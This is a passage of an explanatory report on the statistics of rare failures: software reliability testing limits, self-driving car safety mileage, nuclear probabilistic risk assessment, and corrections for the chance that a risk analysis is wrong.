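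Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, reached the same conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also published in 1993. They considered a requirement of one failure per billion ten-hour flights. If a system just met it, testers running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies. Butler and Finelli then looked for ways to shorten the testing.

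One approach is to keep fixing bugs and extrapolate the improvement in reliability. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from six programs. Even for the program that improved fastest, finding the last bug that needed to be removed would take 45,000 years. Testing tends to find the frequent faults early, so each later fault takes longer to appear and removing it helps less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to gain confidence that it hasn't except another long run without failures.

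Another shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the versions vote. If each version fails once in a million executions, independently of the others, and the program runs once a second, the chance that two fail together within an hour is about 1 in 93 million. Without independence, it could be as high as about 1%. In the best-known experiment, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence predicts. Backup units have the same problem, but here the shared causes are the difficulty of the task and the habits of programmers.

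Tests also cannot confirm independence at the low failure rates that matter. In an example from Butler and Finelli, the versions would fail together about once in 10 billion hours if they were independent, but they actually do so once in 10 million hours. A hundred years of testing would probably not reveal the difference.

The developers' track record adds only limited evidence. If a method has produced n successful systems out of n, and nobody had a view on it beforehand, the chance that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten therefore leave a 1 in 12 chance of failure. "Success" means that the earlier systems really met the ultra-high requirement, which nobody could have checked. Mathematical proofs of correctness can contain mistakes, and they apply to a formal description of the software and its surroundings, which may not match reality. Littlewood and Strigini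 accepted that all this evidence combined supports a stronger claim than any one piece, but they expected the gain to fall well short of what was needed.

### Objections, and what people do instead

Some writers have defended numerical estimates of software reliability. In *Reliability Modeling for Safety-Critical Software*, Schneidewind (1997) argued that reliability predictions could increase trust in the Space Shuttle's flight software when combined with risk analysis and rules for when to stop testing. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argued that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all, and that those who only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

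These claims are compatible with the 1993 argument, which is about extreme figures, not software in general. Butler and Finelli found an exception. If a system receives one input a day and testing that input takes a tenth of a second, the wait for a failure drops from 1.14 million years to 1.3 years. Flight controls handle ten or more inputs a second, so testing them this way saves no time. It could save a great deal of time for an emergency shutdown system, which may go years without a demand.

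Looking back on the debate in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) corrected a common misreading by other authors, who had credited them with a fixed limit, often 1 failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. Littlewood and Strigini had meant that the limit depends on the system, the evidence and the confidence somebody wants. Faster computers had since made very long simulated tests practical, but testers now had to ask whether the simulation was faithful and whether the program that marked each answer right or wrong could be trusted.

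Some of Littlewood and Strigini's critics rejected probabilities for design faults altogether, as a waste of effort and a temptation to self-delusion. Others used the 1993 argument to defend the avionics rules, which prescribe good practice and don't require a failure probability for software. Littlewood and Strigini replied that choosing between sets of practices means judging which is more likely to prevent accidents, which is a question about probability. The reply is strongest against the defenders of the rules, because the inability to show that a system meets a failure probability of one in a billion is no reason to think that good practice achieves it.

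According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, one part of IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommends statistical testing at the standard's strictest safety level, but another part states that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

The most practical alternative is to require less reliability from the software. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidance that did not allow anyone to assume safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Separate protection has to provide any further reliability. Supporting a claim of one failure in 10,000 demands at 95% confidence takes 29,956 failure-free demands, which is a lot of testing but feasible. By 2011, however, the protection system of a proposed British reactor had to fail no more than once in a billion demands, a hundred times stricter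 than the equivalent figure for Sizewell B 20 years earlier.

*Design for Validation*, written after the Airbus A320 had made airliners dependent on flight-critical computers, proposes building systems whose reliability does not depend directly on quantities nobody can measure accurately. Another approach is to treat proofs and careful development as evidence that a program has no faults. Littlewood and Strigini call the probability that it has none the "probability of perfection". As with the new rocket, the resulting distribution for the failure probability has a lump at zero.

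Some systems cannot be tested realistically. Bement, Booker and colleagues (2000), in *Testing the Untestable*, give the examples of nuclear weapons under a test ban and crewed craft for Mars. They recommend combining the available tests with expert knowledge, simulations and historical records. This produces a figure where testing alone would not, but when tests are scarce, the figure depends mostly on the experts and the models.

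### How many miles for a self-driving car?

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, of the RAND Corporation, applied the zero-failure bound to self-driving cars. American drivers had a fatality rate of about 1.09 per 100 million miles in 2013, as Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) recount in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*. To show with 95% confidence that its cars were at least as safe, a company would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. (That is 3 divided by the human rate, as the rule of three requires. Conservative Bayesian inference can give anything from 69 million to 476 million miles, depending on what the assessor believed beforehand.)

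A fleet that is safer than human drivers could easily fail this test. A fleet with half the human fatality rate would have a 22% chance of completing 275 million miles without a death, and one with a tenth of the human rate would have a 74% chance. After one death, the required distance would rise to about 435 million miles.

These distances no longer look out of reach. Waymo (2026), the company that grew out of Google's project, reports more than 220 million miles without a human driver by the end of March 2026, compared with the 1.4 million miles of road tests that Google once offered Congress as evidence. The new total is still short of RAND's figure. Even if nobody had died in any crash over that distance, the upper bound would be about 1.36 deaths per 100 million miles, which is above the human rate of 1.09.

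Rates are easier to estimate for more frequent events. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers in the same areas, counting crashes regardless of fault. It reports 82% fewer crashes that caused any reported injury, 82% fewer in which an airbag deployed, and 94% fewer that caused serious or fatal injuries. According to Waymo's safety hub, the last figure amounts to 47 fewer crashes, which implies about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had about 50. If the 50 is exactly right and crashes happen independently, the 95% confidence interval for the 94% reduction is about 82% to 99%.

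The interval is wide because it is based on only three crashes, but it is far from zero. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, which covers 56.7 million miles, reports intervals of similar width, including one from 76% to 98%. It also found no statistically significant increase in any of 11 crash types. This is only mildly reassuring for the rarest types, because a real increase could go undetected with so few crashes.

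None of this directly measures deaths. To infer a similar reduction in fatal crashes from the 94% reduction in serious ones, we have to assume that the cars avoid both kinds equally well.

### What can go wrong with the count

All these calculations treat each mile or use as an independent trial with the same chance of failure. If 1,000 simulated runs consist of 100 scenarios repeated ten times each with identical results, there are only 100 trials, and the bound is 2.95% instead of 0.3%. Partly correlated runs give a bound between the two.

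The calculations also assume that the design stays the same, but companies keep updating their cars. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) suggest that a simple, separate safety system might keep the overall failure rate constant while the driving software changes. But they treat a major software change, or a move to another country, as the start of a new and unknown rate. If only Waymo's latest 50 million miles counted for the current design, and there were no deaths in those miles, the upper bound would be 6 deaths per 100 million miles, over five times the human rate.

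A record also applies only to conditions like those it was collected in. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, object to using one overall failure probability for machine-learning components, because a camera-based system, for example, is more likely to fail in heavy rain than in clear weather. They estimate a probability for each situation, then weight the results by how often each situation occurs. Suppose a car completes 1,000 test drives without a failure, 990 of them in dry weather and 10 in rain. The overall bound is 0.3%, but the bound for rain alone is 26%. The 0.3% bound has little support for a rainy city, because only 10 of the drives were in rain.

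Testers can also miss failures. If they notice only half of them, the bound should double to about 6/n, but they may have no way of knowing this. Missed events in the baseline also distort comparisons. If human drivers leave many minor crashes unreported, the recorded human crash rate is too low and self-driving cars look worse than they are.

Finally, the result depends on who the cars are compared with. RAND's 1.09 is a national average, while Waymo uses human crash rates on surface streets, which suit a city taxi service better. Both benchmarks average over all drivers, including drunk and exhausted ones, so a car can beat them and still be worse than a careful, sober driver. The result also depends on which cities are included. In release notes from September 2025, Waymo (2025) made no comparison for Atlanta or Mountain View because it had driven too few miles in either, and it left both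 out of the combined result. It had no reported crashes in Atlanta and two in Mountain View that damaged only property. Waymo added Atlanta to the analysis in 2026. Waiting for more miles is reasonable as long as the company sets the minimum mileage before it sees the crash data.

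## Building a figure from a model of the plant: nuclear power

Counting works for self-driving cars because a fleet can cover hundreds of millions of miles. The world's nuclear power reactors had run for only about 15,000 reactor-years by the end of 2013. Even if none of them had had a serious accident, the rule of three would show only that such accidents happen less often than about once in 5,000 reactor-years. That figure would also be an average over many designs and sites, whereas a regulator has to decide whether one plant may run.

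Engineers therefore calculate a figure for each plant from the failures of its parts. Pumps, valves and generators fail often enough for engineers to count the failures. A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) combines the failure probabilities of these parts with the probabilities of human errors and outside events such as floods. Its best-known result is the core damage frequency, the expected number of events per reactor-year that damage the fuel badly enough to threaten public health if radioactive material escaped.

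### From a power cut to a damaged core

Reactor fuel keeps giving off heat after shutdown, so most plants need electricity to cool it. A small assessment can start with the loss of power from the grid. The NRC guide *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (NUREG-2201; Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016) uses an example frequency of 0.05 per year for this event, or once in 20 years on average.

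The analysts next draw an event tree, which branches wherever a safety system can either work or fail. Suppose the plant has two emergency diesel generators, either of which is enough. If both fail, a steam-driven pump can cool the core for a few hours while crews reconnect the grid. The tree then has four outcomes:

| Diesels | Steam pump | Grid back in time? | Outcome | Frequency per million years |
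|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one works | Not needed | Not needed | Safe | about 50,000 |
| Both fail | Works | Yes | Safe | 6.4 |
| Both fail | Works | No | Core damage | 0.71 |
| Both fail | Fails | No | Core damage | 0.37 |

To find the chance that both diesels fail, the analysts draw a fault tree. They start from the failure and work back to its causes, joining the causes with AND or OR. Both diesels fail if diesel A AND diesel B fail for separate reasons, OR if a shared cause such as contaminated fuel stops both. A real fault tree would continue down to individual relays and maintenance mistakes.

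The industry record given earlier, with 214 failures, puts each diesel's failure probability at 0.28%. Suppose that 5% of those failures have a cause that stops both diesels. The chance of losing both is then

(0.95 × 0.00284)² + 0.05 × 0.00284 = 0.000149,

or about 1 in 6,700. The shared cause accounts for 95% of it. An analyst who forgot shared causes and simply squared 0.28% would get 1 in 124,000.

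Suppose also that the steam pump fails 1 time in 20, and that crews fail to reconnect the grid in time on 1 occasion in 10. The core damage frequency from this starting event is

0.05 × 0.000149 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 0.00000108 per year,

or about 1 in 925,000. A full assessment does the same for pipe breaks, fires, earthquakes and other starting events, then adds up thousands or even millions of accident sequences.

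Nobody knows these inputs exactly, so the analysts give each one a distribution. A computer draws a value from each distribution, calculates the core damage frequency, and repeats this thousands of times. If the two diesels share an unknown failure probability, both must get the same value in each run, for the reason given earlier for backup units. In one run, the grid might fail every 12 years and a shared cause might account for 12% of diesel failures, which gives a core damage frequency of 1 in 240,000. In another, the grid might fail every 30 years and a shared cause might account for 2%, which gives 1 in 3.2 million.

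Suppose the inputs have lognormal distributions, with a 95th percentile of twice the median for grid failures, five times for the shared fraction, and three times for the chance that neither the steam pump nor the grid saves the core. About 90% of the results then lie within a factor of seven or eight of the median. More than half of this spread comes from the shared fraction. Knowing the diesels' failure probability exactly would hardly narrow the range, because the estimate is based on 214 failures and is already precise.

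### Mean against median

The calculation produces a whole distribution, but a guideline needs one number to compare with. For a lognormal distribution, the mean is the median multiplied by e^(σ²/2). Here σ is ln(r)/1.645, and r is the ratio of the 95th percentile to the median. All the distributions below have a median of 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year:

| 95th percentile (per 100,000) | Mean (per 100,000) | Probability that the true value is below the mean | Share of the mean that comes from the top 5% of values |
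|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.25 | 63% | 16% |
| 10 | 2.7 | 76% | 40% |
| 30 | 8.5 | 85% | 66% |
| 100 | 50 | 92% | 88% |

If a guideline set a limit of 5 in 100,000, all four plants would meet it using the median. Only the first two would meet it using the mean, and only the first using the 95th percentile.

The NRC generally uses the mean. Siu and colleagues admit that it has no everyday meaning. In the second row it differs from both the median and the most likely value, which is about 0.14 in 100,000. They defend it because it is clearly defined, easy to compute and, unlike the median, takes some account of the long upper tail. Means can also be added. If a plant has ten accident sequences, each with a median of 1 in a million and a 95th percentile ten times that, adding their means gives the plant's mean, 2.7 in 100,000. Adding their medians gives only 1 in 100,000, which is not the plant's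 median.

Regulatory Guide 1.174, the NRC's guidance on changes to a plant's licence, gives the narrower reason that the NRC developed its guidelines with mean values in mind. The staff considered setting a second limit, for example on the 90th percentile, but decided that one limit was enough.

The drawback of the mean, shown in the last column of the table, is that it depends more on the top 5% of values as the distribution gets wider. Those values usually have the least evidence behind them. Two teams could agree about nearly everything else and still put the same plant on opposite sides of a limit because they disagree about those values.

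This is one reason not to treat the comparison as a pass-or-fail test. The NRC deliberately blurred the boundaries in its guidelines, and it also considers traditional engineering analysis and safety margins. Much of its work concerns how core damage frequency changes when an operator modifies a plant, and it uses an increase of 1 in a million per reactor-year as a marker of a small change. Analysts can estimate a change more reliably than a total, because many errors in the model affect the before and after figures in the same way.

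### What the sampled range leaves out

The NRC divides the epistemic uncertainty in an assessment into three parts. Parameter uncertainty concerns the input values, such as the diesels' failure probability. Model uncertainty concerns whether the equations and assumptions describe the plant correctly. Completeness uncertainty concerns what the analysts left out, knowingly or not.

Sampling deals with parameter uncertainty. For model uncertainty, analysts usually rerun the assessment with a plausible alternative and check whether the decision would change. According to Siu and colleagues, the American standard requires analysts to describe these uncertainties but not to put numbers on them, and published ranges typically cover only parameter uncertainty.

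The omitted part can be large. A study in NRC's lecture slides compared a model of fire spreading along electrical cables with experiments, and estimated that real fires spread about 15 times faster than the model predicted, with a 90% range from about 4 to 57 times. Sampling the model's inputs would not have revealed this without also allowing for error in the model itself.

Completeness is harder still, because analysts cannot run an alternative they haven't thought of. Suppose the small assessment above has missed a flood, expected once in 10,000 years, that cuts off grid power and disables both diesels. If the steam pump and the repair crews perform as well as before, the flood adds 14.5 in a million per year to the core damage frequency. That is 13 times the original figure and far outside its sampled range.

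The small assessment could miss the flood because it multiplies the frequency of grid failures by a diesel failure probability measured in many different conditions. Wortman, Kee and Kannan (2021), in *Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?*, argue that core damage calculations cannot account for this kind of dependence between starting events and the systems that protect against them, and so tend to be too low. "Cannot" seems too strong for a flood that somebody has thought of, because analysts can add it as a separate starting event, as they do, with difficulty, in assessments of external hazards. Bensi, Mohammadi and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty in External Hazard Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)*, point out that analysts usually describe a flood by its height, even though waves, debris and erosion can also break a barrier. Few experiments have tested how barriers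 fail. Analysts also tend to study earthquakes, winds and floods separately, and may miss what happens when they combine.

Some failures surprise everybody. Wortman and Kee (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Reactor Safety*, describe a shutdown at the South Texas Project in December 1995, when 3 of the reactor's 57 control rods stopped a few inches short of full insertion. The rods had passed their drop test after the last refuelling. Engineers eventually found that fuel assemblies became prone to buckling after time in the reactor, a problem nobody had known about in reactors of that type. The design had enough margin for the rods to shut down the reactor anyway.

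A quantitative assessment has to leave out failures nobody has discovered, but its estimate of the total risk may still not be too low. Wortman and Kee conclude that these omissions always make the assessment too optimistic. The omissions lower the estimate, but other errors can raise it. Siu and colleagues note that the experts behind early assessments gave higher frequencies for starting events than later statistics showed.

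### Fifteen years of error bars

Hanauer, an official at the Atomic Energy Commission, which regulated reactors before the NRC, had doubts about the first full assessment before it began. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* quotes him as asking, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" Earlier estimates of accident probabilities had been very inconsistent.

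The result was the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), led by Norman Rasmussen and usually known by its report number, WASH-1400. It gave a median core-melt probability of 5 in 100,000 per reactor-year, or 1 in 20,000. According to the National Academies' *Science and Its Limits*, Rasmussen later argued that this might be wrong by a factor of about 10 either way, so the true value could be from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 200,000.

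The NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1978), Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues could not tell whether the study's core-melt probability was too high or too low. They were certain that its error bands were too narrow, but added, "We cannot say by how much." They blamed a lack of data, poor statistics, inconsistent handling of uncertainty from one step to the next, and an inability to quantify shared causes of failure. They also did not believe the study's claim that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people added almost nothing to the risk.

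Lewis and colleagues still thought event trees and fault trees were sound and wanted the NRC to use them more. One of them, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever give high confidence that the risk of a core melt was well below the limit set by operating experience. In a January 1979 statement quoted by the campaign group WISE International, the NRC responded that it did not consider the study's figure for overall risk reliable.

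*WASH-1400* (1981), a paper in *Nuclear Technology*, reports that the Electric Power Research Institute, which does research for the utilities, accepted that the Rasmussen study's error bounds were perhaps understated, but not that they were "greatly understated". *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, by the contractor Science Applications, Inc., concluded that the study's mean was probably 12 times too high and its error bars too small by a factor of 13. Lewis said on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, a television programme, that he thought Rasmussen agreed that the uncertainty was understated.

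The next large assessment, NUREG-1150, came out in 1990 and covered Surry, Peach Bottom, Grand Gulf, Sequoyah and Zion. For accidents that start inside the plant, NRC's *Perspectives and Uses*, part of that study, reports that the 95th percentile was between 10 and 100 times the 5th. Rasmussen's factor of 10 either way also puts the top of the range at 100 times the bottom, so the range had not become consistently wider after 15 years of work.

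The medians for Surry and Peach Bottom were lower than in WASH-1400, but the old and new ranges overlapped. Analysts had discovered that Surry's coolant pump seals could fail, which raised the estimated frequency of small leaks there tenfold. The owners had meanwhile connected the safety systems of the site's two reactors so that each could back up the other, and the overall figure fell.

Grand Gulf had the most striking result, a median of about 1 in a million with a 95th percentile above 1 in 100,000. The NRC warned readers to treat any core damage frequency below 1 in 100,000 with caution, because events outside the study might matter more than the events it covered. That warning is useful for any very low figure. By 2016, according to Siu and colleagues, estimates for new reactor designs ran from 1 in 500,000 down to 1 in 25 million.

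Many later assessments gave no error bars. Siu and colleagues collected estimates for 61 American reactors, mostly from 2008 or later, and the operators had typically not quantified the uncertainty. The estimates ranged from about 4 in a million to 1 in 10,000, with an average of about 1 in 20,000. That average equals the median in WASH-1400, but this is largely a coincidence, since the 1975 study did not quantify the risk from earthquakes or from fires inside the plant.

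### Three accidents or eleven?

The core melt at Three Mile Island in March 1979 came after only about 700 reactor-years of operation by light-water reactors, the most common type. At 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of a core melt by then was 3.4%. At Rasmussen's upper figure of 1 in 2,000, it was 30%. If his range spans the 5th to 95th percentiles of a lognormal distribution, the chance averaged over that distribution was at most about 9%. The accident was therefore unlikely under the study's estimates, but not unlikely enough to refute them.

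WASH-1400 did better at describing how an accident might happen. It named small leaks and human error as important contributors to the risk, and both played a part at Three Mile Island. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not reflect this finding.

Chernobyl followed in 1986. In 2011 a tsunami led to meltdowns in three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi. Siu and colleagues count 15,182 reactor-years worldwide up to the end of 2013, but the number of events to set against them depends on who is counting:

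| What counts as an event | Events | Reactor-years | Frequency per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three accidents, with Fukushima as one | 3 | 15,182 | 1 in 5,100 |
| The same, with each Fukushima reactor separate | 5 | 15,182 | 1 in 3,000 |
| Adding Fermi 1, an early American reactor | 6 | 15,400 | 1 in 2,600 |
| Adding five more early or disputed cases | 11 | 14,400 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Only boiling-water reactors with containments like Fukushima's | 3 | 1,900 | 1 in 630 |

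The last three rows use counts by the physicist Thomas Cochran, made after Fukushima. With six events, the 90% credible interval runs from about 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 1,400. This interval is too narrow because the calculation treats the three Fukushima meltdowns as independent, although the same tsunami caused them all.

Other researchers have enlarged the sample by including less severe accidents. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015), built a database with more than three times as many accidents as studies that relied on the official international severity scale. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) claims that the industry underestimates the frequency of accidents costing over a billion dollars by a factor of about 100. A larger sample improves the statistics, but a billion-dollar loss is a different event from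 core damage, so this factor cannot be applied directly to a core damage frequency.

All these counts give frequencies well above the American model average of 1 in 20,000. Siu and colleagues reply that a worldwide average doesn't give the frequency for any particular plant, because it ignores differences in design, site and operators, as well as changes since the 1950s. Among American boiling-water reactors alone, modelled frequencies differ by a factor of 20. The NRC's staff gave a similar answer when a member of the public asked them to use global statistics in renewing the Davis-Besse plant's licence.

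They are right about the individual plant. If a plant has a high sea wall and its diesel generators on a hill, Fukushima is weak evidence about its risk. But the models can also be tested as a group, even if the plants differ. Multiplying each plant's modelled accident frequency by its years of operation and adding up the results gives the number of accidents expected under the models.

This test can be done roughly for the United States. At the recent average of 1 in 20,000, the country's 3,839 reactor-years would produce 0.19 core damage accidents, with a 17% chance of at least one. There was one, so the American record fits the models tolerably well. If reactors all over the world had run at the same average, the expected number would be 0.76, and the chance of three or more separate accidents would be about 4%. This suggests that the world's reactors have on average been more dangerous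 than American reactors are now, according to the American models. It doesn't show whether reactors outside the United States were more dangerous, older reactors were more dangerous, or the models underestimate the risk.

The argument about differences between plants can also be taken too far. The National Academies essay remarks that Three Mile Island differed from the reactors in Rasmussen's study, and that in retrospect one could explain away most of the discrepancy. Chernobyl could likewise be discounted for its Soviet design, and Fukushima for the tsunami. Each explanation has some merit, but if every accident is excused because the plant was different or engineers have since fixed the fault, no accident can count against the models. Siu and colleagues concede that a large gap between the models and the record is a useful reason to re-examine the models.

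Analysts can test the parts of an assessment against experience much better than they can test the whole. Siu and colleagues report that operating statistics agreed reasonably well with the modelled reliability of four out of five types of safety system, and that there were too few data to judge the fifth. This agreement is good evidence about how often diesel generators fail to start, but not about floods that the assessment left out.

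A fairer test of the models as a whole would fix the prediction before the accidents happen. Siu and colleagues put the chance of core damage somewhere in the United States at about 0.5% per year. Over 20 years, that implies about a 9% chance of one accident and about a 1 in 200 chance of two or more. Two separate accidents would be strong evidence that the models are wrong. Twenty years without an accident would be much weaker evidence that they are right, because the chance of that would be 37% even if the true frequency were ten times higher. Confirming an average of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year at 95% confidence would take 60,000 reactor-years without an accident, which is 600 years for a fleet of 100 reactors.

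## Allowing for the chance that the analysis is wrong

Anybody who uses a core damage frequency as low as 1 in 25 million per reactor-year has to trust the analysis behind it. But the chance that the analysts left something out or made an arithmetic error is much greater than 1 in 25 million.

### The sound case and the unsound case

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that a calculated probability of catastrophe holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Write X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound. The total probability then has two parts:

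P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

The upright bar means "given", so P(X | A) is the chance of catastrophe if the argument is sound. Experts usually calculate only that quantity. Suppose they get 1 in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is seriously flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The second part of the formula is then 1 in a million, so the total is about a thousand times the calculated figure. Experts who call a catastrophe impossible set P(X | A) to zero, which leaves the second part unchanged.

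The correction hardly matters for ordinary risks. An extra 1 in a million makes no practical difference to a calculated risk of 10%.

An analysis can be flawed in its background theory, in the model that applies the theory, or in the calculation. Lord Kelvin put the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years because nobody then knew that radioactive decay heats the planet. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 understood the theory but left the contribution of lithium-7 out of their model, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software produced figures in imperial units and another treated them as metric.

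Ord and colleagues looked for error rates to put into the formula. One statistical model of biomedical publishing implied that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff, who have every reason to be careful, get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong. These rates are rough guides to how often a risk assessment is wrong, but they are far higher than 1 in a billion.

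### The collider example

Ord and colleagues applied the formula to the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, before its first collisions. Some people feared that it would create a black hole or a clump of "strange matter" that would consume the Earth. Physicists answered that cosmic rays cause similar collisions all the time, many at higher energies, without destroying the Moon or the stars.

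A disaster at the collider would have killed at least the 6.5 billion people then alive. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths (the number of deaths multiplied by their probability), the probability of disaster has to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If only 1 in 10,000 arguments as good as the collider's safety report has a serious flaw, the chance of disaster given such a flaw must be below 0.15% to stay within that limit. Ord and colleagues called these numbers illustrative, but they thought it overly bold to assume a chance below 0.15% without a substantive argument, and concluded that the safety report should not be the final word.

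Some of the physicists were far more confident than this. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote the main analysis of the black hole risk, spoke of probabilities below 10^-40 in a talk at Oxford. That may be a reasonable value for P(X | A), but nobody can be that sure that an argument is sound.

The 0.15% is the weak point of the example, because a flaw in a proof of safety doesn't create a hazard. For example, the safety analysis for the RHIC, an older American collider, put the risk from strange matter below 2 in a billion per year of operation, using an argument of about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%. After the RHIC had run for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out a gap in the argument. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence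 than it looks, since nobody would be around to notice if it had not survived. But when they corrected for this, their limit on the risk was 1 in a trillion per year, lower than the original. If P(not A) covers every flaw, including harmless ones, P(X | not A) should be correspondingly low.

### Confidence times claim, plus doubt times worst case

Engineers can avoid choosing a best guess for the unsound case by using the worst value they could reasonably fear. In 2024 Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, gave this upper limit for the chance of an accident on the next use:

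confidence × claimed bound + doubt × worst plausible value,

where doubt is 1 minus confidence. In their example, the developers of a new system claim a failure probability of at most 1 in a billion. The assessor is 99% confident in the claim, and sure that the true value is no worse than 1 in 1,000. The limit is 0.99 × 10^-9 + 0.01 × 10^-3, or about 1 in 100,000. Other inputs give other limits:

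| Claimed bound | Confidence | Worst plausible value | Limit for the next use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 99% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 91,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 99% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 99,990 |
| 1 in a trillion | 99% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 99.9% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 999,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 99% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 9.9 million |

Tightening the claim from 1 in a billion to 1 in a trillion lowers the limit by about 0.01%. A regulator who wants less risk should ask the developers to raise confidence in the existing claim, or to reduce the damage if it is wrong, for example with a separate backup.

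The limit applies to a single use, and treating it as a known probability for each of many uses exaggerates the risk, as the mean did for the new rocket. A known failure probability of 1 in 100,000 per flight gives a 63% chance of at least one accident in 100,000 flights. With 99% confidence in the 1 in a billion claim, the chance of an accident in those flights is at most about 1%, nearly all of it from the possibility that the claim is wrong.

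### When the worst case is certain failure

An assessor who can't rule anything out has to assume that the system might fail every time. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, worked out what follows. If x is the doubt and y is the claimed bound, the limit becomes

(1 − x) × y + x = x + y − xy.

Suppose a system may fail on no more than 1 demand in 1,000, and the developers have evidence for 1 in 10,000. If x is the probability that their claim is wrong and y is the failure probability they claim, the worst-case probability of failure on a demand is x + y − xy. Even with the tenfold margin, this stays within 0.001 only if x is no more than about 0.0009, so the assessor needs 99.91% confidence in the claim. With 99% confidence, the worst case is about 1 in 100, and claiming a lower failure probability can't bring it below that. A requirement of 1 in 100,000 would take more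 than 99.999% confidence. Bloomfield and colleagues doubted that real experts would ever express such high confidence, or that others would believe them if they did.

This severity comes mostly from assuming the worst case. If the assessor could show that the system fails on at most 1 demand in 100, then 91% confidence in the 1 in 10,000 claim would be enough. Bloomfield and colleagues mention such limits but warn that they are harder to defend.

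Assessors already make a crude version of the correction. At Sizewell B, they weakened the reliability claim for the reactor protection system tenfold because they had doubts about how its software had been developed. Bloomfield and colleagues asked 12 experts to judge a safety function from a nuclear case study. Three gave it a very high failure probability. The other nine were about 90% confident that it would fail on fewer than 1 demand in 100, but the mean failure probability in their distribution was about 1 in 100.

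### What accident-free use adds

These limits apply before anybody has used the system. A record of safe use lowers them, and analysts can calculate how fast with conservative Bayesian inference. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) introduced the method. An ordinary Bayesian analysis needs a complete prior distribution, which few assessors can justify. In the conservative version, the assessor states only the beliefs she can defend, such as 80% confidence that the failure probability is at most 1 in 100,000. Many priors fit that statement, so the analyst updates all of them on the record of safe use and keeps the worst result.

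With no record, the worst prior puts the remaining 20% on certain failure, so the limit is about 1 in 5. A single success rules out certain failure. After n successes, the most damaging place for the doubt is a failure probability of roughly 1 in n, because a much higher value would probably have caused a failure by now, and a much lower one would add little to the risk. In symbols, let c be the confidence, d the doubt and b the claimed bound. The limit is the largest value of

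[c × b × (1 − b)^n + d × q × (1 − q)^n] / [c × (1 − b)^n + d × (1 − q)^n]

for any q between b and 1. With 80% confidence in 1 in 100,000, it falls like this:

| Uses without an accident | Limit for the next use |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 5 |
| 100 | 1 in 1,200 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,600 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 54,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 92,000 |

Bishop and colleagues used this example in 2024 and reported that it takes about 1,000 accident-free demands to reach 1 in 10,000. The limit approaches the claimed 1 in 100,000 but never reaches it. A uniform prior would give only about 1 in 1,000 after the same 1,000 successes, so the assessor's initial confidence lowers the limit by a factor of ten. A bolder claim adds little, since 80% confidence in 1 in a billion would give a limit of 1 in 11,800 after 1,000 successes.

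As far as anyone can tell, early use is therefore the most dangerous period, so there is good reason to introduce a new system in small numbers. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a version of this policy for self-driving cars, in which the company deploys the cars in stages and safe operation at each stage supports stronger predictions for the next.

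### Tests that resemble each other

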